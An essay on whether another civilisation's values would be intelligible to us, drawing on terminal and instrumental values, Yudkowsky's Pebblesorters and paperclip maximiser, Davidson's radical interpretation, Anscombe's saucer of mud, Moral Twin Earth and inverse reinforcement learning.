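# Whether other civilisations' values would be intelligible to us, and what cooperation or tourism would require

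## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers have long asked how one person can tell what another values. Another version of the question is whether two civilisations that arose on different worlds could understand each other's values, and how much they would have to value in common to trade, admire each other's work or gain anything from a visit. Nobody has met another civilisation, so the arguments rest on thought experiments and on our own civilisation as the only example.

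Suppose explorers reach a galaxy that another species has rebuilt to its own taste. Shells of machinery enclose most of the stars, and billions of clearly artificial objects drift between them, none resembling anything a human would want in the house. The explorers must report whether anything there is worth admiring, trading for or visiting, and the answers to these three questions could easily differ. A cable that carries current without loss might sell for a high price back home but be of no interest to tourists. Some other object might fascinate visitors for centuries even though nobody would pay to own it.

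### Ends, means and utility

Before they can answer, the explorers need some idea of what the builders wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, distinguishes two kinds of wanting in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In his example, someone wants chocolate, so she wants to drive to the supermarket, so she wants her car keys. When she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she no longer wants the keys. Her preference for the keys was instrumental, because she wanted them only to help her get something else. She wanted to eat chocolate for its own sake, which makes that preference terminal.

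A utility function is a numerical summary of an agent's preferences, in which better outcomes get higher numbers. Take a man whose sister has a dangerous infection. He gives the outcome "sister lives" a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0. He believes that she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, and added up:

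EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it, so he gives her the drug. His utility function doesn't include penicillin itself, and he values the drug only because he believes it makes the better outcome more likely. If he came to believe that penicillin caused the infection, he would stop wanting to give it, but he would care about his sister as much as before.

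An object can show explorers what its builders did without showing whether they did it for its own sake. A ring of mirrors around a star might be a power station, or it might be what the builders wanted power for. People have trouble making this distinction even about their own values. Someone who wants to ban guns may not immediately notice that she wants the ban in order to reduce crime, and that she wants less crime for the sake of something else. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* entry says that nobody knows how well the concept of a terminal value applies to living things. Treating a whole civilisation as having one utility function is an even bigger simplification, though it keeps the arguments exact.

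### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Someone who claims to understand the builders' values might mean only that she recognises that they have some. She might mean that she knows what the builders want well enough to predict their choices. She might mean that she grasps why what they want seems worth wanting to them, whether or not she wants it herself. Or she might mean that she shares their values.

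Recognising that something was built for a purpose seems to require very little knowledge of its builder. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, describes a traveller on a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She doesn't know what it is for, but she concludes that somebody built it for some purpose, because a great many different goals would lead a capable builder to move materials and energy efficiently, and hardly any natural process would produce such a structure.

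How far that reasoning extends is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that artificial agents would seek power and disempower humanity. The traveller can accept this, because she needs only the claim that many purposes require moving energy around, which is much weaker than the claim that most minds would take whatever they could reach.

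The physicist Stephen Wolfram raises a more awkward doubt. In a passage published at Wolfram Science, he observes that without detailed cultural background it is almost impossible to know whether a splash of paint is meant as art. He thinks it is hard to find a system whose details are similar enough to human ones for people to recognise intelligence in it, even though systems that perform sophisticated computations are not hard to find. Pipes and cables are an easy case because they are what human engineers would have built. If Wolfram is right, the explorers will tend to notice the builders' tools but may miss whatever the tools were for.

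An observer can predict much of a species' behaviour without sympathising with its values. Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares most about gathering pebbles into correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, such as 23 or 29, though the Pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct and the story never states the rule. A leader called Biko once declared 91 (7 × 13) correct, and his followers built heaps of 91 for centuries until educated opinion turned against them. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 (19 × 103). The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

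A human visitor who has noticed that the correct heaps are prime can predict the Pebblesorters' settled opinions better than they can. She knows that a heap of 8,051 will not last, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Predicting where a species' opinion will settle is not quite the same as predicting what it will do next week, and she would have done badly with Biko's followers, who were wrong about their own values by this standard. Even if she passes the test of prediction, she may have no idea why anyone would go to war over a heap. She then fails the test of seeing the point, because she doesn't know what is so good about the heaps the Pebblesorters want.

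The four do not form a sequence in which each is harder than the last. Pebblesorters share their values with one another but predict them badly, because none of them has found the rule. Some philosophers would also deny that prediction can achieve much by itself, because they accept the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take the other mind to be mostly reasonable and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

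People often understand why someone values a thing without valuing it themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people would come to agree about what is good, mentions a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Most people can see roughly what draws him, perhaps the completeness of the set or the feel of something that old in the hand, even though they don't want the coins.

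The limiting case is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only terminal preference is for more paperclips. Its utility function is the number of paperclips, so it will choose whichever future has more of them, and in one sense no agent could be easier to predict. An observer could not foresee every move of a maximiser much cleverer than herself, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a strong engine's next move, but she could predict the outcome with some confidence. Arbital pairs it with a diamond maximiser, which would probably mine and transport energy in much the same way but would make diamonds instead of paperclips.

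There seems to be nothing more to understand beyond that. People want paperclips to hold papers together, but the maximiser would want them even in a universe without paper. In these arguments, the maximiser is a test for people with cosmopolitan values, who welcome strange minds and ways of life but still care what they do. They have to decide whether a galaxy of paperclips is another strange way of life or a waste of a galaxy.

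### Values now and values after reflection

Biko's followers and their descendants disagreed about 91, so it is unclear whose opinion the explorers should try to understand. Reflection means revising one's values with more knowledge, time and consistency, as the Pebblesorters slowly did when they gave up on 91.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's name for what a group would want if it knew more and thought longer, and if its wishes converged. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed it as the goal that a very powerful and trustworthy AI should pursue for humanity. Where people's wishes still did not converge, the AI would not intervene.

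In the simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In some sense, Fred clearly wants box B. Other cases need larger corrections. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who believes he wants green shoes outlawed because he is kind. He would drop the idea if he saw how much of it came from bitterness towards the people who wear them. It also describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences, because onions would have to score higher than onions. Reflection might lead him to change one of the preferences, but which one could depend on how somebody explained the problem to him.

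Yudkowsky also allows for extrapolations that go much further, to wishes that a person's present self would find "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible". His example is distant future selves who value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone alive can follow. If so, a civilisation could find the values it would hold after reflection as hard to understand as a stranger's. The explorers would also have two comparisons to make, one of the values the two species hold now and one of the values each would hold after reflection, and the results could differ.

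### Whether a value can be correct

Whether reflection would bring separate species closer together depends partly on whether there is anything for them to converge on. Moral realists think there is: some values are correct whoever holds them, and a mind that lacks them has missed something. Subjectivists think that values depend on the attitudes of the valuer. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another just if you prefer it. (Academic philosophers often file subjectivism as a weak kind of realism. The distinction that matters for the explorers is whether correctness depends on who is doing the valuing.)

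Many subjectivists prefer a more careful version, on which what counts is what an idealised, better-informed you would prefer. Forethought sees a problem with using this version to predict agreement. If there is one correct way to idealise a person, the view relies on something objective, which subjectivists wanted to avoid. If each person may choose how to reflect, it is hard to see why people with different starting views and different ways of reflecting should reach the same conclusions. For readers who find realism confused, Forethought suggests treating the question as a prediction about whether humans, aliens and AIs would all arrive at the same ethical views under the right conditions, or whether agreement requires similar starting points.

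The Pebblesorters are realists about which heaps are correct. They are about to build thinking machines, and they feel safe because they assume any sufficiently clever mind will see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. A clever machine would see that 8 is not prime, but nothing in the story suggests that it would object to the heap.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. Motivational internalism, as Bromwich (2013) defines it, is the thesis that if someone sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something, then necessarily she has some motivation to do it. Laziness or greed may outweigh that motivation. Externalists, according to Finlay's *Metaethics* (2012), claim that moral judgements motivate only contingently, if the person also has some relevant desire. Much of the argument concerns the amoralist, whom the Stanford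 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent to them. Externalists accept that such people sincerely make these judgements. Internalists have to reply that the judgements aren't sincere or that some faint motive is present.

The split changes what the explorers can infer from the rebuilt galaxy. If realism and externalism are true, the builders might know exactly what is good, agree with the explorers about all of it, and have built something else because they never cared. If realism and internalism are true, moral agreement should have had some effect on what the builders did, unless they deliberately avoided finding out what was right. Forethought thinks people would do this, and compares it to many people's reluctance to hear a lecture on how much they ought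 to give to charity. If subjectivism is true, the builders are not mistaken in wanting what they want, though they may have misjudged what they would want on reflection.

### What cooperation and tourism ask of each side

For two civilisations to cooperate, each must have something the other can use, predict the other well enough to know which offers it would accept and which promises it would keep, and expect to do better from the bargain than from fighting or staying at home. Neither has to see the point of what the other values. Dealers can sell Roman coins to a collector without any feeling for Roman portraiture, because they only need to prefer his money to the coins.

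More value overlap, meaning the extent to which two minds' terminal preferences rank outcomes the same way, may not always help cooperation. Two collectors who both want to own every Caesar coin have identical tastes and are rivals for the same few coins. At the other extreme, a paperclip maximiser might trade with explorers for as long as trading brought it more paperclips than taking their ship apart for the metal. How long it kept trading would depend on how well the explorers could defend the ship.

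Tourism means visiting or studying another civilisation for the experience or understanding, not for material gain. Compared with cooperation, it requires less of one side than of the other. The hosts don't need to want anything from the visitors; they only need to let them in and not harm them. The visitors must find something that makes the journey worthwhile, and what that is depends on their interests. An entomologist can happily spend a career studying termite mounds without supposing that termites have a point of view to appreciate. Someone who travels for the art may want to see what its makers saw in it, as people without religious faith often do in a cathedral, and that may require some overlap in values.

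Even then, a visitor could admire the wrong thing. Biko's original heap had 91 precious stones, each of a different type and colour. The Pebblesorters scattered it because the number was wrong, but a human tourist who saw it before then might well have thought it the loveliest object on the planet. It is unclear whether she would have been appreciating something of theirs or only colours she would have liked anywhere.

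## What must be shared to understand what another mind values

Suppose the explorers finally meet one of the builders, and it talks. Nobody from either species has ever learned a word of the other's language, so the explorers will have to work out what the builder is saying before they can ask what it values. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that anyone who comes to understand a speaker in this way will find that it shares some of their values, because they could not have understood it otherwise.

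### Starting without a dictionary

Davidson's argument grew out of a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" whenever another rabbit appears and seeing whether people assent. Their assent gives the guess some support, but it also supports "undetached part of a rabbit", since anyone who sees a rabbit sees part of one. Quine concluded that translators could write incompatible manuals that fitted all the evidence equally well. He thought they could still reject some manuals, because a translator who has the speakers believing obvious absurdities has probably made a mistake.

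Quine called this radical translation. Davidson's version, radical interpretation, has to explain what people think as well as what their words mean. If a man says "Gavagai" when a cat goes by, the word may mean "small furry animal", or it may mean "rabbit" and he has mistaken the cat for one. The interpreter can settle what he means only if she knows what he believes, but she learns most of what he believes from what he says. The introduction to Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) explains that Davidson got around this circularity by holding belief constant. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by her own standards and works out the meanings from there.

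Two essays in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), "Expressing Evaluations" and "The Objectivity of Values", add desires to the beliefs and meanings that an interpreter must work out. People act on what they want as well as on what they believe, so explaining what someone does requires knowing both. On this view, as Myers observes in *Finding Value in Davidson* (2004), the interpreter has to work out all three together rather than settle beliefs and meanings first and desires afterwards.

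Davidson illustrates the difficulty with a climber who wants to see into the next valley. The easier of two mountains may or may not have the view, and the harder one certainly does. He would most like to climb the easy mountain and see the valley, and would least like to climb it and see nothing. Give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0, and put the hard mountain halfway between them at 0.5. If p is the probability he gives to seeing the valley from the easy mountain, the expected utility of climbing it is

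p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so he will choose it if he thinks success more likely than failure. A climber who minded steep slopes less might put the hard mountain at 0.9, and he would choose the easy one only if he were more than 90% sure of the view. Someone who sees a stranger set off up the easy mountain therefore can't tell whether he is confident or lazy. (Researchers on value learning have since proved formal results about how little behaviour alone reveals of preferences.)

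An onlooker who sees many choices can do better. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that if a person's preferences fit a consistent pattern, an observer could in theory work out how strong each of that person's beliefs and desires is. But Ramsey's observer already knows what the options are. The explorers would have to describe them to the builder in words, and they don't know any of the builder's language.

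Davidson's way round this is to let the interpreter begin with one kind of fact, that the speaker would prefer one of his own sentences to be true rather than another. He thinks she can know this before she knows what either sentence means. He then borrows a version of decision theory from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which measures how much someone would welcome the news that a sentence is true. The news that it will either snow tomorrow or not is worth nothing to anybody, so it scores zero. For any other sentence S, the good news and the bad news balance once each has been weighted by its probability:

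P(S) × D(S) + P(not-S) × D(not-S) = 0

Here D(S) is how welcome it would be to learn that S is true. Davidson says he might be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. Suppose each piece of news is worth 1 to him. If he thinks peace 99.9% likely, the equation gives the news of war a value of −999. If he thinks he has a 1% chance of finding a quarter, the news that he won't find one is worth only about −0.01. An interpreter who knew how he ranked these four sentences could infer that he thought the first piece of good news more likely than the second, without knowing that one was about war and the other about a quarter. She would need further comparisons to measure how much more likely he thought it.

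She does need to recognise the word for "not", and some sentence that the speaker finds trivially true. Davidson shows how she could find both. She looks for a way of joining sentences, call it O, such that the speaker never cares which way round they go, so that "S O T" is exactly as welcome as "T O S". Then she builds the compound

(T O U) O ((T O U) O (T O U))

and checks whether the speaker ever prefers both S and "S O S" to it. If that never happens, whatever sentences she tries, O can only mean "not both". "S O S" then means "not both S and S", which is a long way of saying "not S". The compound means that "T O U" and its denial are not both true, which is trivial. The test works because nobody who would welcome the news that S is true would also welcome the news that it is false.

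Once she has worked out the logical words, she can start to interpret the speaker's other words. If he becomes more confident of a certain sentence when it rains nearby, and less confident when the light is bad, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If another sentence seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof, believing it should make him more confident of the first.

Davidson is showing what an interpreter must take for granted at each step, not describing how anybody actually learned a language. She has already assumed that the speaker's preferences are consistent, that he responds to evidence roughly as she does, and that rain makes him think of rain. Davidson holds that she must also start by supposing that the same things attract and repel them both, and give this up only where it fails to make sense of him. He concludes that creatures with thoughts and speech "necessarily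 share their leading values with us".

One might object that an assumption can be necessary for interpretation and still be false. The explorers may be projecting their own values onto a builder whose values are quite different. Davidson replies that this worry presupposes some other idea of what beliefs and desires really are, against which we could check the best interpretation, and that we have no such idea. Readers who think a mind has its contents whether or not anyone could ever interpret it will reject this reply. The more interesting critics accept his account of the mind and ask how much agreement it implies.

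### How much agreement charity secures

Davidson requires less agreement than his conclusion may suggest. He expects interpreter and speaker to disagree in places, and thinks preferences can perhaps differ more than beliefs before they stop making sense. But if the explorers found disagreement everywhere, they would have no reason to think they had translated anything correctly.

Pascal Engel, in the Argumenta collection, doubts that desires are connected closely enough for this kind of interpretation to work. Anyone who believes that a cloud is passing over the sun presumably also believes that opaque things can block light, but someone who wants an ice cream need not want a strawberry one. An interpreter can check each guess about a belief against many others, but she has less evidence for checking her guesses about desires.

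Desires are connected in some ways. A woman who wants ice cream and knows which shop sells it has a reason to go there, and her preferences shouldn't be circular, as they would be if she preferred vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla. But these connections concern means or consistency, and don't limit what she may want in the first place.

Engel thinks the argument could work only for desires that include a judgement that the thing wanted is good. Such a judgement can be mistaken, and people can give reasons for it, so it connects with the rest of what they think much as a belief does. Davidson leaned this way himself, as he found it hard to see how wanting poverty to end could be entirely separate from judging that its end would be desirable. But then the interpreter has to know that she and the speaker judge goodness by the same criteria. As Engel says,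 it would be circular to reply that enlightened people converge on the same criteria, since that is what Davidson set out to prove.

Davidson expected the values of people who fully understood one another and had all the non-evaluative facts straight to converge. Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* argues that Davidson's account of interpretation supports this only for a small set of rather formal values, including consistency, choosing means that suit one's ends, and taking all the evidence into account. If a creature had none of these, we could not say what it thought. The set does not include fairness and justice, which Davidson himself says play no favoured role in working out what people want. Lillehammer remarks that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but that this is little comfort unless there is some prospect of settling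 what justice requires.

More facts might not settle a disagreement about values. Suppose two people agree that whether to compliment a man depends partly on whether it would do him good. They may know everything about the compliment's likely effects on him and still disagree about whether those effects would be good. One could defend a stronger conclusion by saying that the real values are those in the most coherent pattern of desires anyone could have, an idea that Lillehammer links to Myers's work. Lillehammer doesn't claim to refute this idea, but points out that it goes well beyond what Davidson's argument establishes. There might also be several equally coherent patterns.

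The difference between terminal and instrumental preferences makes the gap look wider. Suppose a builder backs away from a fire, mends its ship and gladly accepts spare fuel. The explorers would do the same, so they have the shared reactions to shared causes that charity requires and can begin their dictionary. But a paperclip maximiser would also behave this way, because it has to survive to make paperclips. Its reasoning could be excellent and its beliefs mostly true. The explorers could learn its language and talk with it at length about metallurgy, then discover that they shared none of its terminal preferences.

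Davidson would probably resist this. He thought that an interpreter relies on her norms of "what is valuable in itself" as well as her norms of consistency, and he might say that explorers who find no agreement about what is worth having should suspect their translation. They should at first, but if the maximiser went on to haggle and keep its appointments just as the translation predicted, they would have little reason left to doubt it. Charity seems to guarantee shared standards of reasoning and a good deal of shared practical sense, but not any shared terminal preference.

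In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity. An interpreter should make the pattern of relations among the speaker's beliefs, desires and the world as similar to her own as possible. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who simply maximised Paul's true beliefs would take him to mean the man in the garden. Under Grandy's rule, she would take him to mean the man he can see, and to be making a mistake that anyone in his position would make.

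This handles mistakes better, and Davidson allows for it too, since he says the easiest errors to forgive are those we might have made in the other person's position. It works well for Biko's followers among the Pebblesorters, who trusted their leader and took 91 for prime, as many humans do.

Grandy's rule may help less with values. The explorers would have to ask what they would want if they had the builder's body and history, and they know how wants grow out of bodies and histories only in humans. Davidson thought the question "What would I prefer if I were you?" was unintelligible, because it could equally mean what I prefer now or what you prefer. Grandy's rule lets the explorers allow for much more disagreement with the builder than charity does, but they have to assume that the builder's mind works like theirs. That is reasonable to assume about a guest at a party, but whether it is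 true of a species with a separate origin is close to what the explorers are trying to find out.

### Wanting a saucer of mud

Even with a perfect dictionary, the explorers might report what the builder wants without having any idea why it wants it. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this kind of problem in *Intention* (1957). Suppose a man says, "I want a saucer of mud." We ask him what for, and he says it isn't for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we would press him to say what is desirable about having one. He might say that it is for a model garden, or that he likes the smell. She calls such an answer a desirability characterisation. If he has none, she thinks we can't make sense of his claim to want the mud.

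Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks that much of the puzzle about wanting a saucer of mud is grammatical. A man who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant means he wants to eat one, while on a river bank, rod in hand, he means he wants to catch one. Listeners supply the missing verb from what they know of human life, but they don't know which verb to supply for a saucer of mud. If the man says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, everyone knows exactly what he wants. They may conclude that he is odd, but they can do so only because they understand him.

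Lenman separates two complaints that he thinks Anscombe conflated. We may be unable to tell what someone is supposed to want, or we may know what they want and be baffled that anyone should want it, as with a passenger who asks for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane. A clearly stated object is enough to make a desire intelligible in the basic sense. This distinction is close to the one between predicting a value and seeing its point. Lenman's argument is a good reason for the explorers to keep those two apart, since they can know what a builder wants, and arrange to sell it some, while still being baffled that it wants it.

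Lenman also suggests how we might come to understand a desire that baffles us. A strange desire looks senseless on its own. But if a man wants to turn on a radio because he expects to enjoy the music, and knows that he would regret a life without pleasure, each desire helps to explain the others. Lenman contrasts this with a creature whose only desire is to keep eating plankton, and doubts that it would form the concept of a reason. The paperclip maximiser is a puzzling case by this standard. It has many consistent instrumental preferences, but they all serve to make paperclips, and nothing else it wants explains why it wants paperclips.

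Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, replies that a desire can still baffle us in the way that matters even when its object is clearly stated. A woman who compulsively washes her hands can say that she wants it to be the case that she washes them seven more times, and we still don't understand her. Yao explains what is missing by drawing on P. F. Strawson's work on reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and admiration, which people feel towards one another as fellow agents. We resent a man who does something cruel, but if he carefully lays out all the green books in his house on the roof for no reason (another of Anscombe's examples), we don't know what to feel. We stop responding to him as an agent, at least in this part of his life, and begin to think about how to treat, study or avoid him.

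If the man with the books told us that covering the roof with them was intrinsically good, we still wouldn't understand why he wanted to do it. Yao concludes that a desire is intelligible only if its object has some quality that a human being could plausibly find attractive. The quality need not be good, or even seem good. "Because it's so shiny" and "because it's so huge" are both intelligible answers. Bad things are undesirable, but people often want them. Yao coins the word "adesirable" for things that hold no attraction for human beings at all, such as rubbing one's face along the north-east sides of buildings.

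Yao is writing about human desire, and her account has an awkward consequence if one extends it to other species. What attracts a creature presumably depends on what kind of creature it is, so a desire that is adesirable for us might be as natural to the builders as liking shiny things is to us, and they could resent and admire one another over it. The explorers might discover that builders find such things attractive, but they would learn only how builders tend to behave. That knowledge would not enable them to feel the attraction or imagine feeling it. If Yao is right about humans, seeing the point of a value requires some overlap in what two species find attractive. They need not share the value itself, since most people who understand the coin collector own no Roman coins, but charity cannot guarantee the overlap.

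### What Davidson and Anscombe would make of the Pebblesorters

The Pebblesorters test both accounts, because a human visitor who knows the rule about primes can predict every one of their settled verdicts and still see no point in any of them. Davidson could point out that she and they have much in common, since Pebblesorters also argue and expect reasons to count. He held that a dispute about values is genuine only when the parties share criteria that determine who is right, and the war over 1,957 illustrates this well. Neither side could state the criterion, but they shared it, so both saw that the philosopher's two heaps mattered and stopped fighting.

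None of this makes humans and Pebblesorters agree about heaps. Davidson says that disagreement about general principles is usually harder to make intelligible than disagreement about particular acts, and the Pebblesorters' principle covers every heap in the world. But he allows that if speakers apply a word very differently from us, we may decide that they mean something else by it. The visitor could translate the Pebblesorters' word for "correct" as "prime". Then they no longer hold a bizarre moral view, and their beliefs about which heaps are prime are true except for a few mistakes over numbers like 91. But the visitor now has to report that they fight nuclear wars over whether a number is prime, which is also bizarre.

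If Anscombe asked a Pebblesorter what is good about a heap of 23, it could only answer "It's correct", and it is hard to say whether she should accept this. She didn't insist on answers that decent people would endorse. In one of her examples, a Nazi who is about to die sets up a mortar to kill Jewish children, because it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour that way, and she treats "befits" as a desirability characterisation. Yao explains that such a man is intelligible because it is all too plausible that a human being should think genocide good, even though it isn't even plausibly good. People know what it is to feel that some conduct befits them. They also know what it is to care about doing a thing correctly, which may be why the Pebblesorters seem half-familiar on first reading. Without the word "correct", a Pebblesorter simply wants there to be heaps of 23 and can't say why, which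 is very like wanting a saucer of mud.

### Whether an alien "good" means good

Whether to translate the Pebblesorters' word as "correct" or "prime" is an instance of a problem that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised in the early 1990s by adapting a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam held that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, because those are the substances each people has always dealt with. If an Earth chemist says "Water is H₂O" and a Twin Earth chemist says "Water is not H₂O", both can be right, because they are talking about different liquids.

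Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, hoped to explain "good" in a similar way, as referring to whatever property in the world causally regulates people's use of the word. Horgan and Timmons replied with a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. Suppose that our use of these words ultimately tracks how well things turn out, while theirs tracks whether people keep certain rules regardless of the results. Horgan and Timmons also suppose that the Twin Earthlings are more prone to guilt than we are, and less prone to sympathy. If moral words worked like "water", an Earthling who said that breaking a promise was right because it saved a life, and a Twin Earthling who said it was wrong, would be talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons think that hardly anyone will believe this, because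 the two seem to disagree about what is right.

They conclude that the property a moral word tracks doesn't fix its meaning. The natural alternative is that its role fixes its meaning, so any word that guides choice, praise and blame as "good" does means "good". On this view, the Pebblesorters disagree with us about ethics, because they believe a heap of 8 is wrong and we believe it isn't. Many readers will feel that this can't be right either. Yudkowsky himself thinks the Pebblesorters don't disagree with us about what is right, because they are asking a different question.

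Davidson's approach may explain why the two stories prompt different intuitions. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings would agree about most cases. Both would condemn a man who killed his aunt for her money, so when they disagree about promises, they seem to be disagreeing about the same subject. Pebblesorters and humans have no such agreed cases. On this view, whether an alien word means "good" is partly a matter of degree, and for some species in between, the question may have no definite answer. Janice Dowell has argued that our intuitions about how to translate an imaginary people's words are poor evidence about what those words mean. If so, Moral Twin Earth proves less than its inventors thought, though explorers would still have to choose a translation.

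Whether a dictionary translates the Pebblesorters' word as "good" or "prime" may matter less than it seems. Lillehammer makes this point about two people who use "justice" by different criteria. We can say that they have different concepts and so don't strictly disagree about what is just, but if the two concepts recommend incompatible actions, somebody still has to decide which to follow. Similarly, if human settlers want to pave a beach where Pebblesorters have built a heap of 103 pebbles, both parties can accept that 103 is prime and that paving would be convenient, and still be in conflict. A careful dictionary would give both what the word tracks and what its speakers do about it, because an explorer who read only "good" would expect kindness, and one who read only "prime" would not expect a war.

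### Reading too much in and giving up too soon

Charitable interpretation makes it easy to find human motives where there are none. Suppose the builder says it wants a star. It might want to own the star, look at it, use it for fuel or put it out. With the man who wants a fish, listeners can infer from the restaurant or river bank whether he wants to eat it or catch it. Human listeners will fill in the builder's meaning just as easily, but without a familiar setting to guide them.

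A visitor can also mistake her own reasons for those of another mind. A visitor to the Pebblesorters may think that a prime heap appeals to them because nobody can divide it into equal shares. This is a respectable desirability characterisation, and it could appeal to a human. But the Pebblesorters have never noticed that their heaps are indivisible, so it is doubtful that they value the heaps for this reason. The visitor can test her idea against its rivals in cases where they predict different behaviour. If Pebblesorters care about indivisibility as such, we might expect them to prefer cakes that nobody can share out equally. If they care only about pebbles, she has probably found a reason why she might like prime heaps herself.

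Davidson insists that charity is different from advice to take a generous view of other people's motives. We can follow or ignore that advice only once we understand people well enough to know what their motives are. The explorers can apply charity faultlessly and still conclude that the builders are monsters.

The opposite mistake is to decide that there is nothing to understand. Davidson's argument could lead to this mistake, because he concludes that a creature which cannot in principle be understood in terms of our beliefs and values is "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". As the Argumenta introduction sets out the reasoning, if every attempt to translate some noises fails, we have no ground for calling them a language. If only some attempts fail, the successes already give us common ground. But the conclusion covers only creatures that cannot be understood even in principle,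 and a real interpreter knows only that she has failed so far.

Davidson himself gives a cautionary example. Darwin took the natives of Patagonia for simple brutes whose language was a series of grunts. Thomas Bridges, a missionary there in the 1880s, found that their language had a complex structure and a vocabulary nobody had suspected. Other Europeans had noticed that such languages seemed to have few words for moral ideas and inferred that their speakers had no such ideas. The travel writer Bruce Chatwin, Davidson's source for the story, thought they had looked in the wrong place, because ideas like "good" mean nothing unless they are rooted in things.

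Unlike Darwin and the Patagonians, the builders and the explorers belong to different species, and the builders may be much cleverer. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could never understand Maxwell's equations, though the equations would still be true. The case suggests that two species might understand each other perfectly well about fires and fuel, even if one couldn't understand most of what the other cared about. It doesn't show that a mind could be wholly closed to us, since nine-year-olds and adults can talk about rabbits.

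Yao's account shows why it is more dangerous to decide that a creature's behaviour has no intelligible motive than to wrongly credit it with a human one. People who decide there is no motive tend to stop treating the creature as somebody who could have a complaint, and start managing it. This mistake is also harder to correct. An explorer who credits the builders with a human motive will sooner or later make a bad prediction and can think again, but if she decides that they have no motives at all, she will probably stop looking for them.

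## How value-learning research infers preferences when people differ

The explorers could also learn what the builders want without talking to them, by watching what they do. Value-learning researchers try to get machines to do this with humans, using their behaviour, choices or speech. Because a machine needs every assumption spelled out, this work shows unusually clearly how much an observer must assume before she can infer preferences from behaviour.

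### Working backwards from choices

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to earn a high total. Chess has an obvious reward function (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but nobody knows exactly what to write for cleaning a table. The inverse technique takes a record of what somebody did in each situation and looks for the reward function that best explains it.

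To say what counts as explaining a choice, researchers need a formula for how people choose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists arrived independently at much the same one. Let Q(a) be the value to the chooser of taking action a, counting the immediate reward and a discounted sum of the rewards it expects later. The chance that it takes action a is

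P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, and σ measures how erratic the chooser is. Suppose a builder often comes to a certain fork and takes the left tunnel 88% of the time. Then

Q(left) − Q(right) = σ × ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2σ

so the left tunnel is worth about 2 more to it than the right, in units of σ.

Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used the technique on a large scale, fitting a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A program that copied past trips could also predict many journeys, but a reward function helps more when circumstances change. For example, economists have estimated Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes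 on new cars, then used the estimate to predict how they would respond to a tax cut.

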